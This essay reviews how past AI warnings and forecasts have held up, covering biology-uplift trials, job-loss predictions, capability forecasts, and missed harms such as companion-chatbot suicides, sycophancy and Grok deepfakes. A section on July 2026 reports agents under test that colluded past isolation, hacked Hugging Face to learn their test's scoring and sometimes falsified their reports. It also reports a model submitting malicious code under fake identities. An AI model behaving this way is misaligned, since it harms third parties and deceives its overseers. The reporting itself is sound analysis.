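OpenAI's trial, published the same month, had 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Some used only the internet and others also used GPT-4. Graders marked their written answers out of 10. With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave at most a mild uplift.

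Gary Marcus, who usually accuses AI companies of exaggerating, thought OpenAI had understated this danger. The company had used a stricter statistical test because it was making many comparisons, and he argued that a less strict one would have found a real effect. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in 2024 and also found no significant uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind.

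### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used on any earlier model, including filters to block help with biological and similar weapons and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models were dangerous enough to require these safeguards. It said it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was that dangerous.

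Part of its evidence was another trial with written plans. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These ratios are large, but they come from small groups. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that even the best plan in a similar trial contained critical mistakes that would make it fail in the real world.

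Anthropic's decision was a precaution, so it should be judged on what the company knew in May 2025. Filters that sometimes block a biology student's question do far less harm than a pandemic would. Nobody had yet run a large trial in a real laboratory, so Anthropic had little evidence to justify leaving the filters out.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A month later, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began a large laboratory trial. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off.

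In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these were the core tasks. The researchers who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
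|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better at growing cells, but that difference was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. One significant result among many comparisons could easily be luck.

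Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Specialists and superforecasters had expected novices to do better and AI to help much more. They predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Participants were mostly undergraduates, and about four in five studied science or engineering, so they resembled the people with basic technical training whom Anthropic's safeguards were meant to stop. The result is therefore relevant to Anthropic's decision, though only in hindsight.

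### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. When a trial finds no significant difference, AI may have had little effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect its effect.

So few people completed the core tasks that Active Site's trial could reliably detect only very large effects. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had a 36 percent chance of detecting the increase. It would have missed a rise to about 17 percent roughly one time in four. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

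To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86 percent. People in the AI group also got further through the work, doing better at 21 of 22 steps.

The combined analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had finished. But it helps put an upper limit on estimates of the danger. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, but probably did not triple their chance of success on a typical laboratory task.

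A modest uplift on these tasks also does not establish a modest uplift in building a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some steps, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. The nine people who completed the core tasks therefore did not show that they could make a dangerous virus on their own.

Researchers would need some 300 to 400 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6 to 12 percent. They could also measure partial progress, which many more participants achieve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected other obstacles to stop many of the people AI had helped in the laboratory.

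### Trials that age within months

AI companies launched four new frontier models during the eight-week trial, according to METR (2026), which employs one of the trial's senior researchers. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. METR proposed running such trials about twice a year and testing several models at once, because a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

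A later analysis suggests that the models' age mattered. For one of the core tasks, Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made it look as if most had failed because they lacked practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had gone on to use the right materials and method. Of those 29, 41 percent succeeded, about twice the rate the original figures implied.

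The chatbots had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work for the biosecurity group SecureBio and for RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the others, so the rest might not have done as well even with perfect advice.

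Computer-based trials have found much larger effects than laboratory trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 to just over 17 percent. The study describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", and a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The uplift is still large and statistically solid, and the models were from the same generation as those in Active Site's trial. With AI, novices can evidently learn to answer virology questions well before they learn to do the laboratory work.

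The newer trials say little about novices in a laboratory:

- Biologists with AI: in a 2026 trial with 33 participants, Anthropic found that people with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with AI, scoring 0.64 out of 1 compared with 0.37 without it. Graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable.
- Novices with two rival models: the AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a planning exercise for 20 people, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The difference was not significant.
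- AI without a person: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out laboratory work in a simulation, according to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 offers novices "material bio uplift", but that does not follow from its result. A tie between two AI models can't show how much either helps novices beyond what the internet already offers, and a trial with 20 people could easily miss a real difference. Anthropic's result is stronger, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that only Anthropic runs trials of this kind with experts, and that outsiders can't repeat them.

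Anthropic's evidence of real misuse also involves experts. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says that in September 2026 the company described five worrying cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research. If AI contributes to a biological attack, the attacker may be a trained scientist who works faster with its help. The 2023 warnings would then have been right that the weapon would be biological, but wrong about who would use it.

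Amodei's 2023 claim was probably too early for novices. Two years later, in the summer of 2025, models without safety filters did not give participants in Active Site's trial all the missing pieces. His three-year deadline passed in July 2026, but we don't know whether he was right by then because nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from that year.

### Amodei's forecast about jobs

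In May 2025, the month in which Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, Amodei also gave his best-known warning about jobs. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in the next one to five years. A record of the claim would look like this:

- Speaker: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.
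- First event: half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear.
- Second event: unemployment reaches 10 to 20 percent.
- Place: not stated, though he was addressing the US government and public.
- Conditions: none in Axios' summary.
- Date: between 28 May 2026 and 28 May 2030.
- Probability: "could", with no number.
- Test: for unemployment, the monthly US rate. For entry-level jobs, there is no official count, because nobody has agreed which jobs qualify.

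By early December 2026, 18 of the 60 months had passed, leaving about three and a half years. The quickest version of the forecast, in which all this happens within a year, has already failed.

Amodei repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in January 2026, again with a range of one to five years. If listeners move the deadline each time he repeats the forecast, they will never be able to test it. It is fairer to keep the May 2030 deadline for the first version and record the second separately, with a deadline of January 2031.

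Amodei's account of what AI will do to work has also changed, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people may do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. A month later he suggested that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both could turn out to be right for different occupations, but together they make it harder to say which outcome would be evidence against his predictions.

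The unemployment half of Amodei's forecast has another weakness as a test, because American unemployment could reach the forecast level before 2030 for reasons other than AI. A financial crisis pushed it to 10 percent in October 2009.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made an earlier forecast about jobs at a conference in Toronto in November 2016, where he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten-year deadline passed in November 2026.

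Hospitals still need radiologists. American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

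His prediction about what software would be able to do was at least partly right, because software has become very good at finding particular problems in scans. His advice about jobs assumed that a machine that reads scans better than a radiologist would replace the radiologist. But radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Doctors may also order more scans if they become quicker to read.

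Training a radiologist takes years, so if medical schools had taken the advice, hospitals would have begun to run short in the early 2020s, and nobody could have fixed the shortage quickly. A false alarm about jobs can therefore do real harm when people choose their careers based on it.

Radiologists kept their jobs because the software could only read images, which is just part of their work. Amodei describes AI as a "general labor substitute for humans", which would take over the remaining tasks as well. The radiologists' case is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will replace a whole occupation because it has one of the skills involved, but a weaker reason to doubt Amodei's forecast, which is about AI that can do nearly everything.

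Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, thinks AI isn't yet that general. In July 2026 he wrote that there was no occupation in which Claude handled every task, and that complex work still needed people to direct Claude and catch its mistakes.

### What the employment figures show

The US unemployment rate was 4 percent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). It had been about 4.2 percent when Amodei made his forecast. For the rate to reach even 10 percent, about 10 million more Americans would have to be unemployed.

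Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the unemployment rate fell because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can understate job losses. But even if all of those million people had lost their jobs to AI, counting them would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent, and many had probably retired or left for other reasons.

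Job losses in one group may also not show up in total employment. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to study people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. By June 2026, employment in this group was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no such gap, and employers seemed to be hiring fewer young people rather than firing more of them.

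Employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while employment in the others grew by about 10 percent. The 19 percent gap combines these two changes, so it does not mean that young people lost 19 percent of their jobs.

Some young people may also have moved from exposed occupations to other ones. Suppose each group employs 1,000 people, and 50 who would have become programmers become nurses instead. Exposed occupations then employ 950 people and the others 1,050, a gap of almost 10 percent, although nobody is out of work.

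Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before people widely used chatbots, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology companies or account for rising interest rates, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the work.

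SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing weakens the case that AI is the main cause, because OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT until November 30 of that year.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in a government survey of graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when many were looking for their first job. Unemployment among them was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly more than among older graduates or young people without a degree. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result.

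Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had already been reducing hiring since 2023, their baseline would include part of its effect. As with Active Site's trial, the lack of a significant increase doesn't rule out a small one.

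Fairlie and Wu list four other studies, including one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that found sizeable harm to workers in occupations exposed to AI, and four that found little effect or pointed to other causes. They also mention that Sam Altman had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has.

Anthropic's data are consistent with the less alarming studies. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers, though hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened. A company may prefer to publish reassuring research about its product, but this research contradicted Anthropic's chief executive. McCrory also made a prediction that people can check sooner. He did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher by July 2027, "at least not because of AI".

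The harm so far is much smaller than Amodei forecast. The closest measure of the first event he forecast is the 11 percent fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, and some of that fall probably has other causes. If the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured keeps growing by about 4 points a year, it will reach roughly 35 percent by May 2030. That would be serious but still well short of half, and part of the gap would again come from growth in other occupations.

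A straight-line projection may be wrong, though, if AI is improving at an increasing rate. Anthropic published three scenarios for the US job market in September 2026, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) took its headline from one of the possible results, a loss over four years. That loss could be larger than the one forecast in 2025. If a quarter of white-collar jobs are entry-level, losing half of those would remove only one white-collar job in eight.

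### What a trial and a labour statistic can each prove

In its trial, Active Site randomly chose which participants could use AI, so a large gap between the groups would have been hard to explain by anything other than AI. But the result applies only to the models and tasks tested, and to people like the participants. It can't show how many people would attempt an attack or how well they would do with next year's models.

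Unlike trials, employment figures cover real employers and workers, and each month's figures include the effects of whatever AI people are using by then. They can show that unemployment hasn't reached 10 percent, but not why young people are having trouble finding certain jobs, because nobody chose at random which occupations AI would affect.

Economists could run trials too, for example by giving AI tools to some companies and not others and comparing how many people they hire. But a company with AI might hire more staff because it was taking customers from companies without it, so the trial could appear to show AI creating jobs while the economy as a whole lost them.

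Counting attacks is a poor way to judge the biological warning. Large biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be likely even if AI had doubled the risk. The evidence has to come from trials, which need to be repeated over time.

Job losses on the scale Amodei described would probably show up first in hiring, and then in unemployment among exposed workers, while governments could still respond. But a successful biological attack might be the first clear sign that earlier trials had missed a risk. That is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for adding safeguards against biological misuse than for, say, telling students to give up on a profession.

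## Harms that were understated or missed

A miss, meaning a harm that came without an adequate warning, embarrasses hardly anyone, because if nobody warned of the harm, critics have no statement to quote. Amodei's forecasts about jobs and biological weapons can embarrass him because he made them publicly and people can compare them with what happened. Critics were still bringing up GPT-2 seven years later because they could mock a dated announcement from OpenAI.

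Harms that were understated or missed can also take a long time to become widely known. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot. Most people first heard of him that October, when his mother sued the chatbot's maker, Character.AI. Such harms are easy to overlook because the conversations are private and each case affects a single family. A record compiled from famous warnings will therefore include too few of them, which makes people who warn look worse than they should and people who said nothing look better.

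### Searching backwards from the harm

To correct this, start with harms that have happened and work backwards. For each one, record:

- Harm: what happened, to whom, and how good the evidence is that AI caused it.
- Warning: who described the danger first, and how specifically.
- Response: who dismissed or ignored the warning, and what reason they gave.
- Opportunity: whether anyone who heard it could have prevented the harm.

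Looking back for warnings that came true can give too much credit to lucky guesses. If people publish 500 warnings about AI, and each has a 2 percent chance of resembling some later harm by luck, about ten will look correct even if nobody had any insight. A warning deserves more credit if its author specified who would be hurt and how, and didn't also predict dozens of things that never happened.

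A warning can also be inadequate because it is phrased so mildly that few people notice it. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes a post from that November by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Wennerberg complains that dry qualifiers obscure such claims. If the harm came, Shlegeris could fairly say that he had warned of it, but most people would never have heard the warning.

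### Forecasts of AI progress that were too low

Underestimating what AI can do gives people a reason to dismiss warnings about more capable systems, though it isn't a harm in itself. Participants in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, whose results showed no link between accuracy and fear of extinction, also forecast how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

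| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups thought the Olympiad result very unlikely, but the experts gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the experts get about 2.5 for that question and the superforecasters about 3.8.

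All four results depended on how quickly the same kind of model improved, so they aren't four separate mistakes. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

Later forecasts of mathematical progress were further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though he had given this only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was among the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's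 forecast "pure fantasy". People who dismiss forecasts can therefore also make mistakes that can be quoted against them, though critics seem less eager to collect these than failed warnings.

Even people who expect fast AI progress have underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, she called her forecasts much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours on the same measure (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours.

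More forecasters admitted errors that November. Lifland and colleagues, who had just moved their dates much earlier, published possible reasons their model had been wrong but could not settle on one. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

But scores can rise faster than usefulness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on employment by now and were right. The fact that experts underestimated AI's abilities is therefore a reason to raise estimates of what AI will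 be able to do, but not to raise every estimate of harm by the same amount.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test of hacking skills on which Mythos had done well, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these found a way to communicate while looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

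METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. In about 7 percent of the records METR examined, an agent had falsified what it had done, always on a small scale.

This is better evidence of AI misbehavior than most of what people cite, because the agents attacked a real company and nobody had designed a scenario to tempt them. It still has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that the report disclosed any important removals. METR accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also said it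 worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

METR did not establish why the models were willing to do this. It later called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to its causes, including particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Until one is done, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has fixed the cause or only blocked one way for the models to do this.

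In the same month, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe.

### Who had predicted this, and who had doubted it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro came close to predicting what METR found in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would try to break into other machines and acquire resources, because doing so would help it win. He was right about the kind of harm and the reason for it, since METR's agents also had a harmless goal and chose a harmful means. But he gave no date, and he also expected such a machine to resist being switched off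 and to copy itself, neither of which appears in METR's main findings.

OpenAI published a much more specific warning in September 2024, in the system card for its o1 models. The card describes a security exercise in which the target had failed to start. The model found a mistake in how OpenAI had set up the test and used it to get the hidden text another way. OpenAI wrote that this showed elements of power seeking, but also called it benign. Nearly two years later, a large group of agents reacted similarly when they faced impossible tasks in a security test. OpenAI ran both tests, so it had the opportunity to prevent this.

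Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun were among the best-known doubters. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, their 2019 article in Scientific American, argued that AI would have no urge to dominate people because it did not evolve and so has no survival instinct. The break-in is consistent with that claim, since METR found no urge to dominate anyone. But it shows that the claim was less reassuring than it sounded, because a system without that urge can still do damage if breaking the rules helps it finish a task.

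Cotra, one of the investigators, had worried about behaviour like this for years, yet she titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In it, she calls the attack a major warning shot. The earlier warnings had described the behaviour well but gave little indication of when it would appear or how many agents would join in.

### Flattery and emotional dependence

People have been warning about emotional attachment to chatbots for half a century. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s using simple rules that turned a person's statements into questions. He wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He was alarmed that such a crude program could mislead ordinary people so quickly.

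The warnings became more specific as chatbots improved. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed the danger that people would rely too much on chatbots that seem human. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. In August 2024, OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-4o that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for human company.

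Researchers also warned about flattery before it caused trouble. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that human raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. Training a model on such ratings will teach it to flatter.

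In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users said, and withdrew it within days. The company then explained that it had no pre-release test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had warned, vaguely, that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The people deciding on the release knew this but went ahead because the usual measurements looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it.

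Users had also become attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it that August, so many people protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford (2025) randomly assigned about 1,600 participants to receive flattering or less flattering AI answers about their personal conflicts. Those who got flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted the flattering AI more. This was a short-term effect on what people said they would do, but the random assignment makes it unlikely that anything other than the flattery caused it.

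The evidence on dependence is weaker. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (2025), 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers assigned people to types of conversation, not amounts of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. In other experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely for a while. Both results could be right if chatbots briefly comfort most people but a minority come to depend on them.

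### Suicides and the question of cause

The danger to suicidal users was demonstrated as early as October 2020, when the French health technology company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a possible medical assistant. When a pretend patient asked whether he should kill himself, the model replied that it thought he should. OpenAI already advised against using GPT-3 for medical purposes. That advice would have worked if hospitals alone had decided how to use the technology, but OpenAI later released a general chatbot to the public, and people asked it about whatever was troubling them.

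In March 2023, 11 months before Sewell Setzer died, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot.

Character.AI said it was heartbroken by Setzer's death and announced new protections on the day his mother sued. In court it argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In late 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had a licence to its technology, agreed to settle this case and several others.

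The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its reply to the lawsuit, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Lawsuits, company defences and settlements don't establish what caused a death, since each comes from people with a stake in the answer.

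Counting cases can't show whether chatbots cause suicides either. More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization, or about 14,000 a week. If a tenth of the world's population uses a chatbot and their suicide risk is average, about 1,400 users will die by suicide every week even if chatbots have no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. That estimate includes people in danger whether or not talking to ChatGPT contributed to it.

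Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in 2024, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These were volunteers describing their own past, so their reports are no more reliable as evidence of benefit than a list of lawsuits is as evidence of harm.

Some of the conversation records that families have made public show a chatbot responding dangerously to a particular person. Such responses are serious failures whatever effect chatbots have on the total number of suicides. It is still unknown whether they raise or lower that number. To find out, researchers could compare suicides before and after a company changes its safeguards in some countries but not yet in others, though they would need the company's cooperation.

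### Sexual deepfakes and Grok

The cause of harm is much easier to establish with sexual deepfakes, because the image itself is the harm and the tool's output shows where the image came from.

Warnings about deepfake pornography came almost as soon as the technology did. In December 2017, Samantha Cole reported in Motherboard that an anonymous Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornography with freely available software, and she warned that ordinary people would soon be able to do it to anyone. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornography made without the subject's consent. Public debate at the time was mostly about fake videos of politicians rather than the people this pornography was hurting.

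Companies tended to reply that users were responsible. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in 2022, took that position and expected harmful uses to be a very small share of the total. Even if he was right about the share, the number of harmful images could be large. For example, if people make a billion images and 0.1 percent of them are sexual fakes of real people, there are a million such fakes.

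The Grok episode followed an unusually specific warning. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image tool with a "spicy" setting. Consumer groups asked American authorities to investigate it, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, warned that users would digitally undress other people with it. xAI kept the tool, and in late December Musk's social network X let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Within days, users were replying to photographs of women, and in some cases children, with public requests for Grok to remove their clothes.

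The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group has long opposed Musk, and X once sued it. Its estimate also mixes edited photographs of real people with images generated from text prompts alone, so it can't be used as a count of victims. Even if only one in ten images showed a real person, there would be 20 times as many of them as the videos Deeptrace had found on the internet.

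Musk at first joked about the trend. X then said it would punish users who made illegal images, and it limited the tool to paying customers. In mid-January it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities had opened investigations. xAI had heard the warning in August and could have prevented the harm by making the January change before the trend began.

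### Whether fear of extinction crowded these warnings out

Many critics believe that talk of extinction distracted people from such harms. Wennerberg cites the technology critic Paris Marx, who calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and makes everyday harms seem smaller. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy institute, noted in September that the idea of superintelligence had reached Britain's prime minister and the American president. The Bletchley summit two months later concentrated on extreme dangers.

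Hoes and Gilardi's experiment found that headlines about catastrophe don't make ordinary readers care less about present harms. Legislators don't seem to be distracted either. In May 2025 the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, and only two members of the House of Representatives voted against it. Congress has not yet passed a law on catastrophic risks. In 2025 California enacted a law on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots within weeks of each other.

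People who worry about human extinction also gave some of the earliest warnings about flattery. Cotra wrote in 2021 that training could produce "sycophants", models that seek a person's approval instead of serving her interests. Perez and Sharma studied flattery partly because they feared what stronger models might do to please people.

The best evidence for crowding out comes from inside OpenAI. From December 2023 it had a formal procedure for measuring how much its models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and other weapons. In April 2025 it still didn't test models for flattery before releasing them, and it didn't say until that October that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Its staff can't test for everything, so attention to one danger may well have delayed work on another.

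A commercial motive explains the same facts at least as well. OpenAI said it overruled its testers partly because users liked the model. If fear of extinction were the main cause of neglect, a company without that fear should have done better. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and its chief scientist at the time mocked such fears. Yet Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, but his concern about advanced AI did not make xAI careful with its image tool.

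### Whether doubts about progress caused the misses

Some people who expect rapid progress instead accuse sceptics of leaving the world unprepared by insisting that AI could not do much. This is fair for the capability forecasts, because a government that believed the tournament's superforecasters would have planned for much weaker models than it got.

The harms to users never depended on advanced AI. ELIZA was enough to worry Weizenbaum, and the software behind the first deepfakes ran on a home computer. Weizenbaum was a sceptic about machine intelligence. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written partly by fellow sceptics, warned that people would see meaning and intention in text from systems that had neither. Their low expectations of the technology may have helped them notice these harms by turning their attention to the people using it.

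Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that in Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known 2021 predictions about the years up to 2026, the technical forecasts held up well but most of those about politics and culture did not. Forecasters can extend a trend line to estimate how capable a model will be next year, but they can't use it to predict that a teenager will confide in the model, or that thousands of men will publicly use it to undress strangers in photos.

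Scepticism can't explain the July break-in either. OpenAI believed in rapid progress more firmly than almost any other organisation, and two years earlier it had described a smaller case of the same behaviour. It still ran tens of thousands of agents on a test that included impossible tasks, with a shared system that let them find one another.
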